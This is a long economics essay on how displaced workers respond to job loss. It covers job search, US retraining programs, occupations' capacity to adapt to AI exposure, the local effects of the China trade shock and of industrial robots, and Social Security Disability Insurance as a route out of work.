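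A permanent pay cut can end a job search even if the new pay is still acceptable. Suppose a machine operator earned $5,000 a month and would accept as little as $3,600 (his reservation wage). A month of searching costs him $500 and gives him an 8% chance of a job lasting two years. If he can expect his old pay, that month is worth 0.08 × $1,400 × 24 = $2,688. If he can expect 25% less, or $3,750, it is worth 0.08 × $150 × 24 = $288, which is less than the $500 it costs, so he stops. The value of searching falls by 89% because only pay above his reservation wage counts. If his savings run down and he becomes willing to accept $3,400, a month of searching is worth $672 and he starts again.

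Most displaced workers find jobs, and around half of those who go from one full-time job to another take a pay cut, so accepting worse terms must be more common than leaving the labor force. If displacement weakens workers' bargaining power, pay should therefore fall well before participation does.

A subsidy for lower-paid work can make it worthwhile to keep looking for a job. The federal Trade Adjustment Assistance program (TAA), for workers who lose jobs to foreign competition, offered people aged 50 and over up to half the difference between their old and new wages for two years, to a maximum of $10,000. The machine operator would receive $625 a month until he reached the maximum. His new job would then be worth $3,600 + $10,000 = $13,600 more to him than staying home, and a month's search would be worth $1,088, so he would keep looking. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation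 Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) cites recent evidence that this wage insurance raised employment in the short run and total earnings in the long run.

### How many people retrain

Few displaced workers retrain through public programs, even when they are entitled to. TAA would pay for up to two years of training and provide an income in the meantime. Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, found that only about half of eligible workers used any significant part of the program, and that about half of those, or roughly a quarter of all eligible workers, received training it paid for. Participation varied from under 30% of eligible workers in some states to over 80% in others, which suggests that participation depends a good deal on local administration as well as on workers' wishes.

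The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) is the main source of public retraining money. Jacobs and Canedy examined about 23 million records of participants in its programs, mostly from 2017 to 2023, and found that only about 5% had received training. Most of the rest got job-search help or career advice. The 5% figure understates access somewhat, because many participants came only for help finding a job. Each year, about 200,000 of the 500,000 participants in WIOA's two programs for low-income adults and laid-off workers receive training vouchers.

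Displaced workers have sensible reasons for declining retraining. A 58-year-old who spends two years in a classroom has little time left to earn back the lost wages. Parents need childcare during the course, and trainees still have to pay rent. A worker with a voucher also has to choose among more than 75,000 programs without comparable data on how their graduates fare. Participants who train under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) have a median age of 30, compared with 39 for other participants, and had been earning about half as much.

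### Whether retraining works

Eligible workers were entitled to TAA, so researchers couldn't deny it to a random control group. Schochet and colleagues used propensity score matching instead. They estimated each worker's likelihood of participating from characteristics such as age, schooling, past earnings and local unemployment, then compared participants with other laid-off manufacturing workers in the same areas who had similar scores. About four years after the layoffs, they surveyed 2,054 participants and 1,796 comparison workers, most of whom had lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006.

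Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education or training and 51% earned a credential, compared with 6 weeks and 21% in the comparison group. Yet in the fourth year they earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group and worked about the same number of weeks. Only 37% of those who had trained for an occupation were working in it. Younger participants caught up with their comparison group by the middle of the third year, but older ones never did.

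The program didn't increase the share of people who were either working or training, and slightly reduced it in the first year. If many of these workers would otherwise have been doing neither, the share should have risen, so the training mainly took the place of paid work.

These estimates may understate the program's benefits. Many trainees finished their courses in the middle of the Great Recession, when the comparison workers had already been back at work for a year or two. Matching also can't account for differences the data don't record, such as whether a worker had heard of a good job through a relative and so had no reason to enroll. When Schochet and colleagues compared participants only with people who had used up their unemployment benefits, the program seemed to raise employment and have no effect on earnings by the end of the four years, results they treat as an upper bound on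 its effects.

*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) compares workers whose petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance succeeded with similar workers whose petitions failed, using Census data on about 300,000 people. Before workers can use the program, a government examiner has to decide whether foreign competition caused the layoff. Some examiners approve many more petitions than others, and workers don't choose their examiner, so the comparison relies on a difference that is close to random. Over ten years, approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total, partly because more of them were in the labor force, but the annual gain had shrunk to nothing by the tenth year.

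Hyman's design better guards against hidden differences between the groups, and his data cover enough years to capture late gains. His result includes the effect of income support, which came with approval, as well as any return on a course. It applies specifically to borderline petitions, on which examiners might disagree.

The evidence on WIOA's predecessor, the Workforce Investment Act (WIA), comes from a randomized experiment. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) reports on more than 34,000 job seekers in 28 randomly selected areas. Between late 2011 and early 2013, staff randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first could use only basic services such as job listings, the second could also get one-on-one help from staff, and the third could get funded training as well.

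Over 30 months, half of the people offered both staff help and funded training enrolled in some kind of training. So did 41% of those offered staff help alone, who paid for courses themselves or found other funding. The two groups earned about the same. Because their enrollment rates differed by only nine percentage points, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. If training raised a person's earnings by $3,000 a year, average earnings in the first group would be only 0.09 × $3,000 = $270 higher than in the second. Fortson and colleagues call the result inconclusive and add that a stronger economy or more generous funding might have changed it.

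Nearly four in five people who enrolled in training completed a program, so dropping out doesn't explain the result. Of everyone offered the full set of services, 50% enrolled, 39% completed a program within the 30 months and 29% earned a credential. Trainees with access to counselors were more likely to earn a credential than those without, perhaps because counselors steered them toward courses that offered one.

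Help from staff appeared to work much better than training. In the survey, people who could get this help earned 20% more over 30 months than those with basic services alone. In employers' records, they earned 7% more over three years. On average, they received 27 more minutes of one-on-one help, along with more workshops and skills assessments. A gain of $3,300 to $7,100 is suspiciously large for so little extra help, and the lower figure is probably more accurate. Still, cheap help with finding a job looks like a better option than a funded course for the average job seeker.

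### Whether it moves people into different work

Retraining might raise people's pay but still leave them in jobs that machines are likely to take over next. Jacobs and Canedy tested this with an index that runs from −1 to 1. Half of a person's score is the change in their wages, and the other half is the change in how routine their work is, split equally between mental and manual tasks. A score of zero means nothing changed.

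About 27% of participants with usable records returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. Those who had training did better, and over three-quarters of them earned more afterward, but only 39% moved to work with less routine mental tasks and 29% to work with less routine manual tasks. Truck driving was the most common occupation after training, at 16%, followed by registered nursing at 5%. Some of the wage gains would have happened without training, because people tend to enroll after an unusually bad spell and earnings tend to recover afterward.

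The study provides little evidence about withdrawal because it scores only people with records of both an earlier job and a later one. Anyone who took a course and then left the labor force is left out. The summary statistics rest on 22,972 scores from a one-in-ten sample, which implies that only about 1% of the 23 million records were complete enough to use. Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge that the missing people probably had the worst outcomes. They also point out that the index measures exposure to older kinds of automation. A cashier who retrains as a bookkeeper might score well but be more exposed to AI than before.

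The best results come from sector-based programs, which train people for specific jobs in an industry that is hiring locally, such as IT support or health care, and work with employers on what to teach. Katz, Roth and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of several of these programs in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) and found that earnings after training rose by at least a tenth, and in some programs by around a third. Most of the gain came from better-paid jobs rather than more people working. Jacobs and Canedy also find that employer-led programs do best, especially apprenticeships, which make up 2% of WIOA training.

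Sector-based programs typically screen applicants for adequate reading and math, and staff interview them to judge whether they are motivated and suited to the work. Researchers then use a lottery to decide which of those who pass get a place, so the screening doesn't bias the measured effect. But the trials can't show how the training would affect people who fail the screening. Participants were mostly low-wage workers, many of them young, and all had applied for a demanding course. We don't know whether the programs would help someone very different, such as a 55-year-old claims processor who has stopped looking for work.

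### Which workers exposed to AI could adapt

Manning and Aguirre estimated how well workers in 356 American occupations could cope with losing their jobs. Their index of "adaptive capacity" combines four measures for each occupation:

- the median worker's net liquid wealth, which leaves out homes, vehicles and businesses
- how similar the skills are to those in other occupations, especially growing ones
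- how dense the job markets are where its workers live
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which counts against it

They express each of the four measures in standard deviations from its average, take the mean of the four for each occupation, and rank the occupations. A final score of 0.75 means that the average worker in that occupation is better placed than 75% of American workers.

AI exposure is positively correlated (0.5) with adaptive capacity, meaning workers' ability to cope with job loss. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity. Marketing managers and financial analysts score near the top. Another 6.1 million workers, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, combine high exposure with capacity in the lowest quarter. Most of them do clerical work. General office clerks score 0.22 for capacity and secretaries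 0.14, and the two occupations together employ about 4.2 million people. This group's share of local employment is highest in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices need many administrators.

The index is based on what happened after past layoffs, most of which left other occupations intact. If AI reduced demand for many kinds of office work at once, an analyst's skills would transfer mainly to other jobs that were also disappearing. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge this, and they stress that exposure to AI doesn't mean a job will disappear.

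Counting wealth as part of workers' capacity to adapt complicates predictions of who will leave the labor force, because savings make it easier both to search for a good job and to stop searching. A financial analyst with $400,000 in the bank can cope with a layoff by retiring early, whereas a secretary with $2,000 has to take the next job offered, even at much lower pay. So the workers with the least capacity to adapt aren't necessarily the most likely to withdraw. Many of them will stay in the labor force on worse terms, unless poor health qualifies them for disability benefits or someone else in the household can support them.

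## Trade and robot shocks: what happened in the places that lost jobs

A factory closure also hurts people who never worked there, such as a waiter across the road who loses customers. Economists can measure these wider losses by comparing whole local labor markets, and the growth of Chinese exports gave them an unusually good opportunity to do this. US imports from China rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, after adjusting for inflation. Over the same period, the share of working-age Americans with manufacturing jobs fell from 12.6% to 8.4%.

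### Measuring a local shock

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared the 722 commuting zones of the mainland United States, groups of counties within which most people both live and work. No data show which town's factories lost orders to which Chinese goods. So they divided the growth in imports among the zones according to where each industry's workers were:

exposure per worker = Σ (*a* ÷ *A*) × Δ*M* ÷ *L*

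The sum runs over 397 manufacturing industries. For each one, *a* is the number of workers the zone had in that industry at the start, *A* is the number in the whole country, and Δ*M* is the growth in US imports of that industry's goods from China. *L* is the total number of workers in the zone.

Suppose furniture makers employ 500,000 people nationally and furniture imports grow by $10 billion. A zone with 10,000 furniture workers has 2% of the industry, so the formula assigns it $200 million of imports. If the zone has 100,000 workers in total, its exposure is $2,000 per worker. A zone of the same size with 10,000 people making aircraft parts, which China barely exported, has an exposure near zero. Most of the variation in exposure comes from such differences in what zones make. The size of a zone's manufacturing sector explains less than a quarter of it, and Autor and colleagues control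 for that size, so they are in effect comparing zones that have similar amounts of manufacturing but make different products.

Imports can also grow because Americans are buying more of everything. In that case American factories are hiring too, so a simple comparison would understate the damage. Autor and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a variable that predicts a zone's exposure but should have no other connection with its job market. They chose imports from China by eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Spain, and divided them among the zones using employment figures from ten years earlier. If Spain and Japan start buying Chinese furniture at the same time as the United States, the reason is probably in China. A simple regression links $1,000 of exposure per worker to a fall in manufacturing employment of 0.17% of the working-age population. With the instrument,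 the estimated fall is 0.60%.

The method would still give a wrong estimate if demand for some product had boomed in all the rich countries at once, or if a new technology had weakened the same industries everywhere. Computers are the most obvious candidate, but excluding them made the estimated effect larger. Excluding clothing, shoes and textiles reduced it only to 0.51%. The zones later affected by Chinese imports were also not losing manufacturing jobs unusually fast in the 1970s or 1980s, which makes it less likely that their later losses just continued an earlier decline.

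### Where the workers went

The table gives the effect of an extra $1,000 of exposure per worker over a decade, which is roughly the gap between zones at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure from 2000 to 2007. "College" here means any completed education after high school.

| Change in percentage points of the working-age population | Everyone | College | No college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.60 | −0.59 | −0.58 |
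| Other jobs | −0.18 | +0.17 | −0.53 |
| Unemployed | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.28 |
| Outside the labor force | +0.55 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

In a zone with 100,000 working-age adults, about 774 fewer people would have jobs, 221 more would be unemployed and 553 more would be outside the labor force. The increase in people outside the labor force accounts for 71% of the fall in employment, and for 84% among people aged 50 to 64.

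Average weekly earnings in the zone fell by about 0.8%. Pay and participation dropped together, as one would expect if employers wanted fewer workers, and it's hard to see why attitudes to work would have changed most in the places most exposed to Chinese furniture imports. This is the best evidence that falling demand for workers drives people out of the labor force on a large scale. Pay fell outside manufacturing, probably because former factory workers were competing for jobs in shops and restaurants that had fewer customers. Average pay within manufacturing didn't fall, perhaps because the lowest-paid workers were the first to lose their jobs.

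Some of the rise in non-participation is less worrying than it looks, because the extra non-participants probably include teenagers who stayed in school. The figures cover everyone aged 16 to 64, and Greenland and Lopresti (2016) found that high school graduation rates rose in places more exposed to Chinese imports.

### The place recovers, and its workers do less well

These results compare places at different dates, and the people in a place change. *Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2014) instead uses Social Security records to follow individuals who worked in manufacturing in 1991, wherever they went. From 1992 to 2007, the total earnings of a worker in an industry at the 75th percentile of exposure were lower than those of a worker at the 25th percentile by 46% of a year's initial pay. For someone who started on $40,000, that is $18,400 over the 16 years, or $1,150 a year.

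Low-wage workers lost much more in earnings than high-wage workers. They tended to move to other manufacturing jobs, where they were hit again, while better-paid workers changed employers with little loss and were more likely to leave manufacturing. An early draft by Autor and colleagues also reported a higher risk of leaving the labor force, but the published summary emphasizes lost earnings and frequent job changes. Most of these workers seem to have stayed in the labor force with worse careers, while a minority left it.

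China's share of the US market stopped growing around 2010, but Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) found in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* that the affected places did not recover during the long expansion that followed. In 2019 manufacturing employment was still lower in the exposed zones, and 86% of that loss showed up as a lower share of adults with any job. National unemployment was below 4% that year, so most of the missing workers must have been outside the labor force. The damage was worst in zones with few college graduates and in those that depended on a narrow range of industries.

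Autor, Dorn and colleagues then linked payroll, tax and census records for 43 states to see who held the jobs (*Places versus people*, 2025). By 2019, a zone one standard deviation more exposed than average had lost manufacturing jobs equal to 1.4% of its initial working-age population, about one manufacturing job in seven. It had also gained jobs outside manufacturing equal to 3.5% of that population, and almost all of the net gain came after 2010. So it ended up with more jobs relative to the average zone, yet a smaller share of its adults were working.

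That is possible because the population grew. Take a zone with 1,000 working-age adults, 750 of them employed. It gains 21 jobs, but by 2019 it has 1,042 adults, so its employment rate falls from 75% to 74%. (This fall of about one point is not statistically significant in 2019, though the larger fall in 2010 is.)

The new jobs went mostly to young adults who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants in their first recorded US job. A large majority of the net gain went to women. More than half of the gross gains were in health care and education, and 62% of the net gain was in the bottom third of the pay scale. Former manufacturing workers who moved into other local work accounted for less than 6% of the growth outside manufacturing.

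Autor and colleagues conclude that the original workers mostly stayed in the labor market but did not fully regain their earnings. Among people employed in manufacturing in 2000, the employment rate in 2010 was about one percentage point lower for each standard deviation of exposure, and most of that gap had closed by 2019. These workers had moved toward lower-paying industries, and those who started on low pay did worst.

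The recovery in their employment rate is less reassuring than it sounds, because the study drops people when they turn 65. By 2019 the rate covered only people who had been 45 or younger in 2000, so it excluded the older workers, who are the most likely to leave the labor force.

Much of the shock fell on people who had never worked in a factory. Reduced hiring of those who were under 18 in 2000 explains 56% of the long-run fall in manufacturing employment. Fewer young, native-born white and Black workers took jobs of any kind in the exposed zones. The data include locations only for people with jobs, so we can't tell whether the others found work elsewhere or never started working.

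The studies' population results differ. The 2021 study found modest declines among immigrants and among native-born people aged 25 to 39, while the 2025 study found growth of about 5% in the working-age population, or 3% after adjusting for age structure. The 2025 study controls for fewer of a zone's initial characteristics, which may explain some of the difference. I trust their shared finding of a lower employment rate more than the size of the rebound in jobs.

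### Why few people moved away

Workers in zones exposed to import competition became less likely to take a job in another zone, although economists used to expect them to leave for places that were hiring. In the first two years, the number taking jobs in other zones fell by between 0.4% and 0.6% of the working-age population for each standard deviation of exposure. The flow of workers into exposed zones fell even more. *Places versus people* finds that migration reduced employment in these zones through this drop in arrivals, rather than through more departures.

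People who have just lost a job have less money for a deposit and a moving van, and they rely more on family for help such as childcare. Housing also gets cheaper in a declining town, so benefits and low wages go further there, while homeowners who sell get too little to buy in a prosperous area. The places where a furniture worker would look for work next may have lost factories to the same competition. Autor and colleagues consider explanations like these but can't say which matters most. They find that Black, Hispanic and Asian workers, taken together, moved out of exposed zones more than before, while white workers moved out less.

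Staying in the area makes people who lose their jobs more likely to leave the labor force, because few employers within commuting distance are hiring and looking for work in another state costs far more than looking close to home.

### How many jobs the country lost

Comparisons between places can't by themselves give a national total. Suppose imports close a factory with 100 jobs in one town, while cheaper goods leave households in another town with spare money that supports 40 new jobs. The change in jobs differs by 140 between the towns, but the country has lost only 60. If each town also loses 20 jobs because a shared supplier closes, the difference is still 140, but the country has lost 100. The comparison measures only differences between places, so it misses any effect that is the same everywhere.

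Autor and colleagues argued in 2013 that the national loss was still real, because China was selling the United States far more than it bought from it. They estimated the loss at 1.53 million manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007. That figure counts only the 48% of the variation in import growth that they could trace to changes in China. Counting all the variation would double the estimate, to more than 3 million.

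Other estimates range from about half a million to more than two million lost jobs, but they cover different years and kinds of job. Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019) used a model of the whole economy, with trade and migration between regions, and attributed about 550,000 lost manufacturing jobs to China between 2000 and 2007. The 2013 estimate for manufacturing jobs over the same years is 982,000, which is less than twice as high. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016) reached 2.0 to 2.4 million for 1999 to 2011 by also counting jobs lost at suppliers and local businesses outside manufacturing.

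De Chaisemartin and Lei (2023) raise the more basic objection that the original regression can mislead if imports hurt some zones more than others. Their alternative estimate of the effect on manufacturing employment is small and statistically insignificant, with a wide margin of error. This is a serious criticism of that regression, but it weakens the overall case less, because the case also rests on the records of individual workers and on similar regional losses in Norway, Spain, France, Italy and Britain.

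Exports offset little of the American job loss. Between 2000 and 2012, US manufacturing imports from China grew by $292 billion, while manufacturing exports to China grew by $71 billion. Feenstra and colleagues (2019) found that growth in total US exports was associated with more manufacturing jobs, but growth in exports to China alone had no detectable effect. Consumers gained from lower prices, and in most models the country as a whole benefits slightly. Autor and colleagues accept this but calculate that many commuting zones were worse off even after counting cheaper goods.

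Germany's sales of cars and machine tools to China grew alongside its imports. Dauth, Findeisen and Suedekum (2014), in *The Rise of the East and the Far East*, studied German trade with China and Eastern Europe. Regions that competed with imports lost jobs, as in the United States, but regions that made goods for export gained more jobs than the others lost. German textile workers may have been no better off than those in North Carolina, but Germany as a whole still needed factory labor. In Japan, areas specialized in industries with large import growth from China gained jobs, because many of the imports were parts for Japanese factories.

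### Industrial robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) applied the same approach to automation in *Robots and Jobs*. In their data, an industrial robot is a machine that runs automatically and can be reprogrammed for different physical tasks, such as welding or painting. For each industry, they calculated the growth in robots per thousand workers, minus the growth expected from the increase in the industry's output. They then averaged these figures for each commuting zone, weighting each industry by its share of local employment. To separate the effect of robots from other problems in the US economy, they used the spread of robots in European countries that had adopted them earlier.

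Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment-to-population ratio by about 0.39 percentage points and wages by about 0.77%, compared with a zone that had none. The national effects were roughly half as large, 0.2 points and 0.42%, because other zones benefit from cheaper goods. These national figures are less certain than the local ones because they depend on a model of trade between zones. American industry installed about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. On these estimates, robots did damage, but much less than Chinese imports did.

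Carmakers own a large share of all industrial robots, so the study may partly reflect the decline of Detroit's car industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo also find losses from robots in other industries, which weakens this objection. A second objection is that studies of individual companies often find that firms hire more people after buying robots. But a firm can grow by taking business from rivals that don't automate. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) found this pattern in France, where employment rose at the firms that adopted robots and fell by more at their competitors.

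Germany is again an exception. It has far more robots per worker than the United States, yet Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found no effect on total local employment. Gains in service jobs offset the losses in manufacturing. Many factory workers stayed with the same employer in a different role, and young people entered other lines of work. So robots can put people out of work in one country and only change their jobs in another. Strong unions, works councils and apprenticeships are plausible reasons for the difference, but the study can't separate their effects.

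### How far AI resembles these shocks

Trade and robots eliminated jobs in particular towns, whereas exposure to AI depends on occupation, and every city has bookkeepers, secretaries and customer service agents. Job losses from AI would therefore probably do less damage to individual local economies than the China shock, in which one closure led to others. They would also leave fewer places to move to, although that may matter little if people don't move anyway.

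An evenly spread shock would also be harder to measure. If AI reduced employment by 3% in every commuting zone, comparing zones would show no effect. Future studies that report small local effects will therefore be weak evidence that AI's national effect is small.

The China shock hurt people without a college education most. Their employment rate fell by 1.11 percentage points per $1,000 of exposure, compared with 0.42 for people who had been to college. Many of the workers most exposed to AI have degrees and savings, and graduates have historically been more willing to move for work, so these workers should be less likely to leave the labor force than furniture workers were. Clerical workers without degrees are more like the factory workers, and Manning and Aguirre consider them the group least able to adapt.

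Chinese imports took nearly two decades to reach their peak, which gave employers time to shrink by not hiring. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, about 2.5% of an industry's workers retire each year. By not replacing them, the industry can cut a seventh of its jobs in about six years, or half in 20, without laying anyone off. AI needs no new ports or factories and could spread faster than Chinese imports did, in which case more of the job cuts would have to come from layoffs. But companies reorganize slowly, so AI may take years to replace workers even after it can do their jobs.

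The most important difference is that AI could reduce demand for workers in several of the sectors that kept hiring during the trade shock, all at once. More than 90% of the manufacturing jobs lost to Chinese competition were in the most exposed third of manufacturing, which included textiles, furniture and electronics. Schools, hospitals, shops and offices were still hiring, though mostly not the people who had lost those jobs. But AI can make goods and services cheaper without moving their production abroad, and if the owners and customers spend the gains at home, that spending will create work of some kind.

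Computers may be a better precedent for AI than imports or robots, because they also affected office work across the whole country. *Untangling Trade and Technology* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2012) compared the effects of Chinese imports and computers between 1990 and 2007. Zones exposed to the imports lost employment overall, including clerical and managerial jobs, but zones with a lot of routine work that computers could take over did not lose employment overall. This is a good reason to doubt that a technology which replaces many tasks must push many people out of the labor force. But computers in that period could only follow explicit rules, so people whose routine tasks disappeared could move to work that needed conversation or judgment. AI can now do much of that work too.

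## Disability benefits as a route out of work

Disability payments rose in the places that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports. Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) pays insured workers whom the government judges unable to work. For a laid-off worker in poor health, it can replace much of a lost wage. In July 2026, 6.99 million disabled workers were receiving an average of $1,635 a month (Social Security Administration, *Monthly Statistical Snapshot, July 2026*). Few people who start receiving SSDI stop before retirement age, so displaced workers who start receiving it are unlikely to return to work.

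### Who qualifies

Payroll taxes fund SSDI, and workers are insured only if they have paid those taxes for long enough and recently enough. Most must have worked for about a quarter of their adult lives, including five of the ten years before the disability began, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI)* (2026). Younger workers can qualify with less work. About 162 million people were insured in 2025.

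Someone who stops working usually loses SSDI coverage after about five years, and a young person who never finds a job never gains it. If they become disabled, they can apply only for Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a benefit for people with very little money. SSI paid recipients aged 18 to 64 an average of $785 a month in July 2026.

The Social Security Administration's *How Does Someone Become Eligible?* sets out five questions that decide a claim:

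1. Is the applicant earning more than $1,690 a month ($2,830 if blind)? If so, the agency denies the claim.
2. Does the condition severely limit basic activities such as lifting, sitting or remembering, for at least a year? If not, the agency denies the claim.
3. Is the condition on the agency's list of disabling conditions, or as serious as one that is? If so, the applicant qualifies.
4. Could the applicant still do their previous work? If so, the agency denies the claim.
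5. Could the applicant do any other work, given their health, age, education and experience? If not, they qualify.

To answer the last question, examiners use a grid of rules in the Social Security Administration's *Appendix 2 to Subpart P of Part 404*. Here is how the grid treats people who finished high school long ago, have done only unskilled work, and can no longer do it.

| Age | Can do only seated work | Can also do light physical work |
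|---|---|---|
| 18–49 | Not disabled | Not disabled |
| 50–54 | Disabled | Not disabled |
| 55 and over | Disabled | Disabled |

Two warehouse workers with the same bad back can therefore get opposite decisions because one is 49 and the other 50. Applicants whose skills would transfer to a job they can still do are usually denied at any age. The Trump administration was preparing to make the rules stricter for older applicants, which ProPublica reported could have denied benefits to at least 830,000 people, mostly older blue-collar workers. Officials dropped the plan in late 2025, and it did not reappear in the July 2026 list of planned rules, according to the Empire Justice Center's *SSA Announces Its 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

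Eligibility depends on what a person is able to do, so a lack of vacancies is not grounds for approval. In *Barnhart v. Thomas* (2003), the Social Security Administration had found that a woman whose job as an elevator operator was eliminated could still do that work. The Supreme Court ruled that the agency could deny her benefits without checking whether many such jobs still existed. A bookkeeper who lost her job to software but could still keep books would be denied for the same reason.

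The fifth question does depend on whether other jobs exist in significant numbers, but the agency answers it with occupational data last updated in 1991, according to Nextgov's *SSA abandons planned disability program overhaul expected to cut benefits for thousands* (2025). In its grid, the agency assumes that about 200 unskilled seated occupations exist, with roughly 85% of the jobs in machine trades and benchwork, many of them in factories. So the agency can deny an applicant benefits because of jobs that have become hard to find.

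### What the benefit is worth

The agency averages a worker's past monthly earnings, after scaling up earlier years in line with national wage growth, and then applies a formula that favors low earners. For people who become eligible in 2026, the Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations* gives it as:

monthly benefit = 90% of the first $1,286 of average earnings + 32% of earnings between $1,286 and $7,749 + 15% of anything above that.

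A woman who has averaged $2,000 a month gets $1,386 (0.90 × $1,286 + 0.32 × $714), which replaces 69% of her earnings. Someone who has averaged $8,000 gets $3,263, or 41%.

If the first woman is approved and later finds a full-time job at her old pay, she gains $614 a month before tax, or about $461 after payroll taxes, which is less than $3 an hour. In terms of the search inequality, SSDI has raised her reservation wage almost to the pay she can expect, so even an easy search may no longer be worthwhile.

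She can do some paid work without losing her benefit. If she earns $1,690 a month on top of the $1,386, she has $3,076. If she regularly earns slightly more than $1,690, she eventually loses the whole benefit, and would need a job paying more than $3,076 a month to be better off. She can try working before she risks that loss. In nine trial months she can earn any amount and keep her benefit, and for the next three years the benefit can restart in any month when her earnings fall below the limit.

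Recipients also qualify for Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, after 24 months of benefits. This coverage may matter as much as the check to someone who could otherwise get only a job without health insurance. In *The Effect of Economic Conditions on the Disability Insurance Program* (2021), Maestas, Mullen and Strand estimated that Medicare accounted for over 40% of the cost of the additional awards caused by the Great Recession. Recipients who go back to work while still disabled keep Medicare for at least 93 months after the trial period, so fear of losing it at once is mostly unfounded.

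Even so, few recipients return to work. The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Disability Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) puts the 2025 recovery rate, which covers both medical improvement and a return to substantial work, at 18.7 per 1,000 recipients after adjusting for age and sex. The death rate was 26.3 per 1,000. The recovery rate was unusually high because officials were clearing a backlog of medical reviews, and the agency's actuaries expect it to fall to about 11 per 1,000. Most people leave the program by reaching retirement age, when the payments continue as a pension. Poor health and age explain much of the low rate of return to work, since about 80% of disabled workers on SSDI are 50 or older, but the small reward for working probably contributes too.

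### Why job loss leads to claims

To apply for SSDI, someone with a job has to cut their earnings below $1,690 a month and wait for a decision that may go against them. A person who has just been laid off gives up much less by applying. In *The Rise in the Disability Rolls and the Decline in Unemployment* (2003), Autor and Duggan use the term "conditional applicants" for people who would not quit a job to seek benefits but would apply after losing one. For example, a man with bad knees might work for years at a firm that lets him sit down, and apply only when it closes.

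Some of the clearest evidence comes from coal mining, which boomed in the 1970s and collapsed in the 1980s because of energy prices, for reasons unrelated to the health of people in mining counties. *The Impact of Economic Conditions on Participation in Disability Programs* (Black, Daniel and Sanders, 2002) estimated that a 10% fall in local earnings raised SSDI payments by 3% to 4% and SSI payments by 4% to 7%. People responded more to lasting changes in the local economy than to temporary ones, which makes sense if they have to stay out of work for months to qualify. New claims probably changed by a larger percentage than payments, because most payments in any year go to people who were already receiving benefits.

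Autor and Duggan studied the period after Congress loosened the medical screening in 1984. They estimated that looser screening, weaker demand for less-skilled workers and rising replacement rates together doubled the likelihood that a displaced high school dropout would leave the labor force. By their calculation, this lowered measured unemployment by half a percentage point.

Replacement rates rose without Congress voting to raise them. Suppose a man earns $2,000 a month throughout his career, after inflation. If nobody else's pay grows either, the formula's thresholds are lower than today's, and his benefit replaces about 62% of his earnings. If the national average wage instead grows steadily by 25% in total while his pay stays the same, his benefit replaces about 73%. The agency scales up his early earnings to match national wages, which raises his recorded average to about $2,240, and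 more of that average falls into the 90% bracket because the thresholds also grow with national wages. Growing inequality thus makes SSDI more attractive to workers whose pay is falling behind.

We can roughly estimate how many people take this route from the Great Recession. Maestas, Mullen and Strand compared states where unemployment rose by different amounts, and concluded that the recession caused nearly a million additional applications, of which 41.8% succeeded. That is a little over 400,000 awards. The country lost about 8.7 million jobs, so there was fewer than one additional award for every 20 jobs lost. Only 9% of the additional applicants had conditions serious enough to qualify automatically. Another 33% qualified because they had impairments and no transferable skills, so most of the successful claims depended on the test of age, education and experience.

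In *Understanding the Increase in Disability Insurance Benefit Receipt in the United States* (2015), Liebman instead attributes much of the longer rise to an older workforce and changes in women's working lives, neither of which requires job loss. The actuaries expect men aged 55 to 59 to start receiving SSDI at nearly six times the rate of men aged 35 to 39, so the number of recipients was bound to grow when the baby boomers reached their fifties. More women had also worked long enough to be insured, and insured women became almost as likely as men to claim.

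Autor and Duggan (2006) agreed that women's employment had enlarged the insured population, but thought that aging had contributed little up to then. The Social Security Administration's *DI Disabled-Worker Prevalence Rates* suggests that aging became important later. Between 1990 and 2013, the number of recipients per 1,000 insured workers rose from 25.2 to 59.6. After adjusting for age and sex, it rose from 28.1 to 46.3, so changes in the age and sex mix of insured workers account for nearly half of the unadjusted rise.

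Deshpande, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Historical Rise and Recent Decline in Social Security Disability Insurance Enrollment*, studied a 10% sample of Social Security records and found a smaller role for these demographic changes. Changes in the makeup of the population explained about 20% of the increase in enrollment during the 1990s and 2000s, higher rates of entry about 55%, and lower rates of exit the rest. Low-skilled women accounted for a disproportionate share of the higher entry. These results conflict with Liebman's less than they seem to, because Deshpande and colleagues count women's growing eligibility as a change in entry rather than in the population. On either calculation, the growth of SSDI is a poor measure of how many displaced workers left the labor force.

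### How many recipients would otherwise work

Only some recipients could work. *The Health and Earnings of Rejected Disability Insurance Applicants* (Bound, 1989) estimated an upper limit on the share who would work without benefits by looking at applicants who were turned down. Rejected applicants are healthier on average than recipients, so they are presumably more likely to work. In surveys from the 1970s, fewer than half of the rejected older men were working, so SSDI could not explain most of the fall in older men's participation.

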